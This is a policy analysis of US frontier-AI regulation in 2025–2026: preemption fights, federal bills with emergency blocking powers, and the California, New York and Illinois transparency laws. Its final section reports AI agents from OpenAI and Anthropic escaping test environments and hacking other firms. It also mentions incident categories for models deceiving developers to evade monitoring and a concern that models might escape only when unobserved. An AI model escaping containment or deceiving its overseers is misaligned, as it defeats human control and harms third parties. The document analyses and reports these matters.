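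WLF gives the task force too much credit by calling this its first victory. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and all three parties asked the court to suspend its deadlines because legislators might replace the law, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports. On 27 April, the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended the deadlines until it ruled on an injunction request that xAI had yet to file. It did not decide whether the law was constitutional. The extent of the task force's involvement is also unclear. The Justice Department's announcement quotes the heads of its civil rights and civil divisions, and the department did not answer when Axios asked whether the suit was part of the work under the executive order (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

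On 14 May Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027 (LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026)). The lawsuit may have hastened this, but legislators had already postponed the original law once because businesses had complained. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the case was still open in October.

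In August 2026 Minnesota began enforcing a ban on tools that create fake nude images of real people, with penalties of up to $500,000. The company behind such a tool is liable even if it did not know what a user was doing. xAI had sued in July on free-speech grounds. The Justice Department filed a statement arguing that the law went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry, but it took no position on an injunction (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

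A district judge refused to block the law, partly because xAI had waited too long to ask. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Minnesota says it passed the law partly to combat images of child sexual abuse, but the department criticized it despite the order's exemption for child safety.

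The department does not appear to have sued over the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois, and no court is known to have ruled on any of them. The nearest step came on 19 February 2026, when two House Republicans, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, wrote to urge the Commerce Department to include the RAISE Act in its list (S&P Global Market Intelligence).

This restraint probably has several causes. In both Colorado and Minnesota a company sued first, and Jung notes that the department would face greater obstacles in a case it brought alone. Large developers have mostly accepted the transparency laws, so there may have been no similar lawsuit to join. The order's legal theories also fit these laws poorly. Laws on frontier models do not sort people by race or sex, which rules out the equal-protection argument used in Colorado. There is hardly any federal regulation of frontier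 models for a state law to contradict. And in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states, which makes it harder to strike down a state law just because it affects other states.

The free-speech argument is more promising for a challenger. xAI has used it against another California law, which requires companies to disclose what data they train their models on. A district court refused to block that law, and in July 2026 the state was asking a federal appeals court to uphold the decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A win for xAI would put SB 53's publication duties at some risk, although a court might treat safety information differently from training data.

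The Justice Department set up another AI task force in November 2026 to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). It does not replace the task force that challenges state laws.

### The vote as evidence about restraint

The Senate vote is strong evidence that Congress would not simply ban state AI laws in 2025. Congress has not done so since, although members have drafted bills that would limit state laws in return for federal oversight. The executive order did not achieve a ban either. Six months later, states were regulating AI more and more, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026).

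The vote is weak evidence of whether Congress would restrain frontier AI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a Congress willing to do so had a 95% chance of rejecting the moratorium, while a Congress that was unwilling but wanted to protect children, musicians and state powers might have had an 80% chance. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that Congress was willing should then raise that estimate to about 54%. The size of the majority adds almost no further evidence, because senators who opposed any restraint had good reason to join it.

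The vote is evidence against one part of the pessimist's case, that technology companies get whatever they want from government, because Microsoft, Meta and the president's own advisers lost. But they were trying to change the law, which requires the agreement of everyone who can block the change, while SB 1047's opponents needed only one governor to keep the law unchanged. A federal law that let officials block a dangerous model would have to pass the same institutions that defeated the moratorium, probably with 60 votes in the Senate, and the companies would only need to stop it.

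## Federal bills that pair oversight with limits on state law

After Congress declined to ban state AI laws outright, some members proposed imposing federal duties on developers of frontier models in exchange for limiting states' power to add their own. By December 2026, the strongest bills in Congress had dropped the limits on states. These bills went further than SB 1047 because they would let an official block a model, but none had become law.

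Earlier federal bills got little attention from congressional leaders. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues from both parties proposed a federal office to review frontier models for weapons and cyber risks, but the session ended within weeks. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers put advanced models through a federal testing program before release. A year later, the two were still pressing for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

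### The June draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though states could still have regulated how people used them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. Auditors licensed by the Commerce Department's AI testing center would have checked frontier developers.

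These duties went as far as requiring outside audits, which made them about as strict as the bill the Illinois House had approved the week before. California, New York and Illinois would have given up their own frontier laws for federal rules of similar strength. Trahan's office said these laws would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could enforce the new standards. Roll Call points out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

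Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also reports opposition from labor groups. Industry critics objected to what one called an "aggressive auditing regime" and to the duty to share data.

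### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. One of these four, Scott Peters, had signed the August 2024 letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047. His support for the federal bill suggests that at least some of the veto's backers objected more to a California law than to restraining AI, although growing evidence of danger since then may also have changed his mind.

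Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), duties increase with a developer's size:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report at each release and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for a yearly audit.
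- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed verifier, who judges at least every six months whether its precautions are adequate.

Precautions count as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This can be a weaker test than the reasonable care that SB 1047 required. A hypothetical model with $100 billion in expected benefits and $20 billion in expected catastrophic harm would pass, even if its developer had skipped a $1 billion precaution that would have halved the risk. A reasonable developer would take that precaution, because it would avoid $10 billion in expected harm. The bill also lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so they could not extend it to smaller models if better algorithms made those dangerous.

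The bill's emergency power is much stricter. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one of several kinds of incident. It defines "imminent" as "present or impending", so the Secretary might need to show only that the risk exists now, not that a disaster is close. A court could read the word more narrowly.

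The procedure has two stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must then decide within 30 days and show adequate evidence for the order.
2. The Secretary may then issue a final order, which requires written findings and lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

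Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional claims. A 45-day suspension could therefore begin and end without a judge considering whether it was justified. A company that ignored the suspension for all 45 days could owe $450 million, at $10 million a day, and people who willfully violated it could face ten years in prison.

The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary full power to block a release, and the company would have to challenge the decision afterwards. SB 1047 would have left that decision to a judge.

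The bill would also take some power away from the federal government by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Not long before, on 12 June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The government had therefore already limited access to profitable models without a frontier AI statute. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could probably still use export law this way if they gave a reason other than imminent catastrophic risk.

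In exchange for these duties, states could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. This limit had no end date, unlike the three-year limit in the June draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the targets. States could still protect children, regulate the use of AI and enforce general laws.

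The bill's list of subjects that states could not regulate does not include a ban on dangerous releases. Read literally, the bill would have overridden the mild laws that states had passed but still let states enact such a ban, which was the strictest part of SB 1047. Courts might still have found that a state ban conflicted with the federal scheme.

Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill the most promising proposal to date, partly because it would leave technical standards to licensed verifiers who could update them. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised its narrower preemption in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* objected that the bill's strongest powers apply only above the catastrophic-risk threshold. It also warned that requiring companies to report escapes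 might lead them to train models that try to escape only when nobody is watching.

On the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, were due to introduce another. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the second bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, and require them to be technically able to do so. Its sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment. But the bill excluded incidents during "structured testing", so the emergency power would apparently not have covered a repeat of that escape.

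### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

In September, after a summer of AI incidents, Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were negotiating their own bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026) summarizes the reported terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block unsafe releases, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The law would override state AI laws.

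The senators also discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). They had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

Cruz's role matters more than the details, which could still change. A year after defending the moratorium, he was negotiating over a power to block models. He still wanted to override state laws, but he was now discussing a much larger concession in exchange.

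Safety and consumer groups wanted still stronger oversight in return for limits on state law. ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and others wrote to the Senate on 16 September asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. In a separate set of conditions for a federal law, ARI argued that government should carry out the checks at first, because no market of independent private auditors yet existed. The lack of such a market is a serious problem for the FRONTIER Act, whose regular checks depend on one.

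In October, Politico published Anthropic's counterproposal, a draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would have let the government block a model over risks of about the same scale as those in the FRONTIER Act, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). But the Commerce Department would have needed a court order, and the judge would have decided every question without deferring to the department.

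Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticized the draft for letting auditors certify themselves, which would encourage them to compete by offering easy audits. The draft would also have displaced the three state frontier laws and prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047, noted that judges would have had to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it. Hashim considered the draft's provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

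The debate had moved a long way since 2024, when Anthropic worried about letting California's attorney general seek an injunction before any harm occurred. Anthropic's 2026 draft gave federal officials roughly the same power, and safety advocates attacked the draft as too weak. They objected partly to its preemption of state law, which SB 1047 did not involve, but they also no longer thought a court order was enough.

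### Bills that leave stronger state laws alone

Trahan published a revision of the FRONTIER Act on 19 November. It would keep stronger state laws in force and let federal officials order a developer to correct problems. The July version required the largest developers to respond to a verifier's recommendations but did not itself require them to follow those recommendations. Corrective orders would fill that gap and give officials a milder option than suspending a careless company's model.

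On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy stressed that her state, Utah, could set its own safeguards.

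By 4 December the sponsors had published a full discussion draft, and Democratic Senator Adam Schiff had proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that both bills and the revised FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None of them would preempt stronger state laws.

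| Proposal in 2026 | Strongest restraint | Effect on state frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June | Outside audit, with fines | Displaced for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Suspension by the Commerce Secretary | Disclosure, audit and incident rules displaced with no end date |
| Senate talks, September | Power to block releases | Overridden, to an unsettled extent |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Blocking by court order | Displaced, along with any state power to suspend a model |
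| Revised FRONTIER Act, November | Power to block models, plus corrective orders | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act, November | Emergency power to stop a model | Stronger laws survive |
| MONITOR Act, December | Approval required before release | Stronger laws survive |

### Congress and the president in December 2026

The House referred the original FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September. Any bill that does not pass before the session ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

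Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that they intend to address AI's most serious dangers. They will be able to schedule hearings and votes, but most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto requires a two-thirds vote in each house. There is also a dispute over whether to create a new committee on AI. A single committee could spare future bills the double referral that the FRONTIER Act received, but existing committees would have to give up jurisdiction.

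President Trump's position is unclear. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He could sign an audit law without contradicting either statement, but signing the MONITOR Act would be much harder to reconcile with the second.

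Yet his administration was already doing some of what the bills propose. In June he had ordered voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. By December, Hashim and colleagues thought Schiff's approval requirement would in effect put the administration's existing approach into law. The White House's AI task force had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. These actions are evidence that an administration hostile to regulation can still put pressure on AI companies. But the next president could drop an informal arrangement immediately, and officials can apply one only to companies they dislike.

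### What unenacted bills can show

Members of Congress introduce thousands of bills each session and pass only a few per cent of them. Sponsoring a bill takes little effort and earns some publicity, so even a Congress that would never restrain AI could produce a long list of strict bills. The list is better evidence of which measures politicians can propose without looking foolish than of what Congress will pass. In 2024, opponents could describe SB 1047's court-ordered limits as extreme. By the end of 2026, members of both parties had sponsored bills that would let an official act before going to court.

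The strictest bills may also be the hardest to pass. The June draft offered preemption to companies and to Republicans who wanted a single national rule. The December bills offer those groups much less, so passing them depends more on public pressure. If Cruz and Thune still insist on overriding state laws, the bill with the best chance in the Senate may be one that safety groups oppose.

State laws also affect this bargain. In June, preemption would mainly have freed companies from transparency and audit rules that most large developers could accept. If California adopted the stronger measures Newsom was recommending in November, companies would gain more from a single federal law, and Congress could demand more in return. A state bill can therefore make federal restraint more likely even if Congress later overrides it.

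A recorded vote on blocking power would be far more informative than another draft bill, especially if supporters had a real chance of winning. Members would have to choose between siding with the companies and acting on the danger. The 99–1 vote on the moratorium did not require that choice, and Congress has not yet held a vote that does.

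## The transparency laws that passed in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois enacted laws on frontier models while Congress was still drafting bills. By December 2026, only California's was in force. The laws share most of their wording. They require developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents, but none lets an official stop a release because the model is dangerous.

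Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. In New York, Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment that rewrote it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law takes effect the same day, but large developers there will not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until January 2028.

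The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set, in which California supplied the transparency rules, New York an oversight office and Illinois an audit requirement. The laws' definitions do match almost word for word, so a company that complies with one law has already done most of what the others require.

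### Who and what the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same two definitions.

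Most of the duties apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer still has to publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading people about catastrophic risk. But none of the three laws imposes a fine on a smaller developer that ignores these duties.

Under the revenue test, a company that had raised billions of dollars from investors but had not yet sold anything would count as small, even if it was training one of the most powerful models in the world. SB 1047 would have covered that company, because its test was the cost of the training run. But the new laws have no cost test, so they can also apply to models that cost too little to train for SB 1047 to have covered them.

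The laws set the same thresholds for catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage). The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
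- evade the control of its developer or user.

Read literally, this wording does not cover a hacker who directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, because a human is supervising the model. SB 1047's definition of critical harm included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure for which a model had supplied precise instructions. The new laws therefore miss one of the more plausible ways to misuse a frontier model.

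### Frameworks and release reports

A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The company chooses the content. For example, it must describe its approach to outside testing, but it does not have to have outsiders test its models. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, requires slightly more, because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

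The company must follow the framework it publishes and review it every year. It may change the framework at any time, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report can be very short, with a release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The "system cards" that leading companies already publish with their models meet this requirement if they contain the same information.

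Large developers must send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This is one of the more useful provisions, since companies may use a model in their own work long before the public hears of it. California lets the company choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York and Illinois the responsible office must agree to the change.

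Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not expressly give any official the right to see that version.

### Incidents that developers must report

The three laws recognize four kinds of critical safety incident:

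- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

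Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of even the most dangerous model, the developer would not have to report the theft under these laws until somebody was hurt. SB 1047 would have required a report if the theft increased the risk of critical harm. The harm requirement is apparently also why SB 53 did not cover the 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment.

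California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A California developer might argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until it finished investigating, which could delay the report by weeks. In all three states, if an incident poses imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

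The reports are confidential. Officials will publish only anonymous, combined summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. With so few frontier developers, officials may have to keep the summaries vague to avoid identifying anyone.

### Whistleblowers and auditors

SB 53 protects employees who warn officials or their own managers that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, whereas SB 1047 would have protected every employee. Under SB 53, an engineer outside the safety team who notices something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

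SB 53 gives fairly strong protection to the employees it does cover. An employee who sues only has to show that the warning probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the warning. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel like the one SB 1047 would have required.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has similar protections and amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect any employee who in good faith reports a violation of the act. The amended RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

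Only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report on any material departures from the law and on the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

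The audits required by the Illinois law confirm that companies comply with their own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* overstates what the auditors have to do when it describes the law as enabling independent inspections of AI systems. An auditor could truthfully certify a company that had promised very little and kept its promise. But an auditor who reads the internal test results is more likely than any official to notice when a published summary makes the results sound better than they were.

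### Penalties and the offices in charge

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these fines. A large developer can be liable for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a misleading statement, or not following its own framework. In Illinois, it can also be liable for skipping the audit.

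The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* reports fines of up to $10 million for repeated violations of SB 53, but the statute contains no such figure. *Landmark laws* also says that incidents must be disclosed to the public, but the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. But none of the laws explains how to count violations, so a court that counted each misleading document or each day of noncompliance as a separate violation could impose a much larger total fine.

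California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and in Illinois the emergency management agency shares the job with the attorney general. New York is creating a specialist office within its Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers. Large developers will pay for the office, which can write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting and publication requirements. Of the three states, only New York gives its office broad authority to make rules under the law.

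New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the costs. This resembles a license, but the statement covers only matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

### Comparison with SB 1047

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | Illinois law |
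|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown requirement | Before training | None | None | None |
| Bar on unsafe release | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None | None | None |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Liability for harm | Attorney general could seek damages | None added | None added | None added |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger |
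| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who handle critical safety risks | None | As in California, plus any employee reporting a violation |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, mostly only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". The comparison supports this description, except that the new laws allow fines for a large developer that merely fails to publish its safety plan, which SB 1047 probably would not have.

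The difference is greatest on liability. SB 1047's final text would have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability onto customers, while the RAISE Act expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

The new laws could still affect private lawsuits. They leave existing law in place, so victims of a disaster could sue for negligence and point out that the company had broken its own framework. A court might treat that as strong evidence of carelessness, and the damages could far exceed the fine.

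### A model that helps with a biological weapon

Suppose it is 2028 and all three laws fully apply. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue is about to release a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. In the final tests, people with no laboratory experience use the model to plan most of the steps needed to make a dangerous virus, which they could not do with a search engine. The company's biologists agree that the model gave expert-level help.

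The company does not have to report the result as an incident in any of the three states, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived anyone. If the company already uses the model internally, the danger might appear in its next quarterly summary. But those summaries cover the risks of internal use, so they may not include a test of what customers might do with the model.

If the company's framework promised not to release such a model without certain safeguards, releasing it without them would violate all three laws. The maximum fine for a first violation would be $1 million in each state, or $3 million altogether, which the company earns in under three hours. If the framework promised only that senior managers would weigh the risks and benefits, the company could comply by having those managers meet and approve the release.

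The company could also delete the promise from its framework, release the model the next day, and publish the new version with its justification up to 30 days after the change. But it could not easily keep the danger secret, because its release report would have to summarize the assessment and the results, and a misleading summary would be a separate violation. The company could withhold details that might help someone make the virus, but it would be hard to justify withholding the conclusion.

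An employee on the safety team could warn the attorney general before the release, and the California and Illinois laws would protect them. In Illinois, the auditor would later check whether the company had followed its framework, possibly months after the model went on sale.

None of the three laws forbids a company from releasing a model, however dangerous it is. If the release violated the company's own safety framework, California's attorney general might seek an injunction under the state's general law against unlawful business practices. SB 53 does not rule this out. But the argument would depend on the company having broken a commitment, so it would be weak against a company that had made no relevant one.

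SB 1047 would almost certainly have banned a release with no effective safeguards, whatever the company's protocol said. The attorney general could have sought an injunction and called the company's own biologists as witnesses.

### Compliance so far

Only SB 53 has been in force long enough to produce any record, and much of that record is in confidential reports. The first official summary of incidents is not due until 2027. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

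The leading developers had frameworks before the law required them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one. The California Legislature found in SB 53 that major developers had already made this an industry practice, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or in enough detail. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, an arrangement that lets a company decide which of its promises the attorney general may enforce.

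The best-known alleged violation concerns OpenAI. In February 2026, Fortune reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about the release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as highly capable at cyberattacks. The group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it did not think this model could. It admitted the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

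California's attorney general does not appear to have announced a fine against any developer under SB 53. Companies may be complying, the office may be investigating quietly, or it may not consider a $1 million case worth the effort. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that such a case could be hard, because a company writes its own framework and the attorney general would have to prove that an ambiguous sentence in it meant something the company denies.

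### A cheap concession or a first step

One explanation for why these laws passed is that the industry accepted only requirements that were easy to meet. The major developers were already publishing frameworks and system cards, and the laws let them decide what to promise in the frameworks. None of the three laws includes the provisions that would have burdened developers most, the ban on unsafe releases and liability for harm. At the Illinois signing, Governor Pritzker said many in Congress were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", the Springfield Business Journal reported. The state laws may have passed because those interests could tolerate them.

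Some evidence points against this. Companies would have had little reason to lobby against SB 53 if it placed no burden on them. In their explainer for the United States Studies Centre, Shen and Lim describe AI companies as divided over the law, with Anthropic supporting it early but preferring a federal standard. But the opponents may have worried less about the burden of SB 53 itself than about what legislators would add to it later.

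The second explanation is that disclosure turns voluntary promises into legal duties and prepares for stricter rules. Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety policy risked only embarrassment, unless the breach harmed someone or amounted to deceiving customers. John Bailey takes a version of this view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute. He calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, and he values the laws for holding developers to their safety commitments. The institute generally favors free markets, so his approval suggests that the laws are politically secure, though one would also expect him to approve if they imposed very little.

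Making promises enforceable could lead companies to promise less. A lawyer who reads "we will not release" in a draft framework has good reason to change it to "we will consider whether to release". New York's requirement of detail and the Illinois audit both discourage this, since vague commitments are harder to defend in public, but neither sets a minimum level of safety.

The prediction that stricter rules would follow has been fairly accurate so far. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, and within ten months Illinois had copied most of it and added an audit. The Illinois Senate voted 52–5 for the bill, according to MeriTalk SLG, and was almost as united as the House. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same core elements in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The June 2026 federal draft had similar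 reporting duties, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Newsom's November proposal, described in Rubio-Licht's *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (2026), went further still.

The Illinois audit is better evidence than Newsom's proposal that disclosure leads to restraint. Newsom made his proposal after a summer of AI incidents, and he might have made it even if SB 53 had never passed. The Illinois House approved its audit in May, before that summer, which makes it more plausible that one transparency law led to a stronger one. But an audit still leaves the decision to release a model with the developer.

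## The 2026 AI incidents and Newsom's return to the vetoed measures

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped the companies' closed test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' systems. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, without a person approving each one. By November, Newsom's office was referring to dozens of such escapes. In Executive Order N-9-26, Newsom also mentioned apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, and hacking by agents that sometimes went undetected for months.

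In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic found fault with both its tests and its models. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. Engineers can correct a misconfiguration quickly, but training a model to stop when the evidence changes is much harder.

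### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident

In the incident that mattered most in California, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

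Of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident, the hack most resembles "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but none of the published accounts mentions anyone being hurt. The hack also fell far short of the law's threshold for catastrophic harm.

SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law excludes behavior that a test was designed to provoke. A lawyer might have argued that the escape qualified, but getting past a barrier is not necessarily deception, and the officials evidently did not read the clause as covering the hack.

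Officials might still learn something about such incidents from large developers' regular summaries of internal risks, which Cal OES describes in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But a company could comply with the reporting requirement without mentioning any particular escape.

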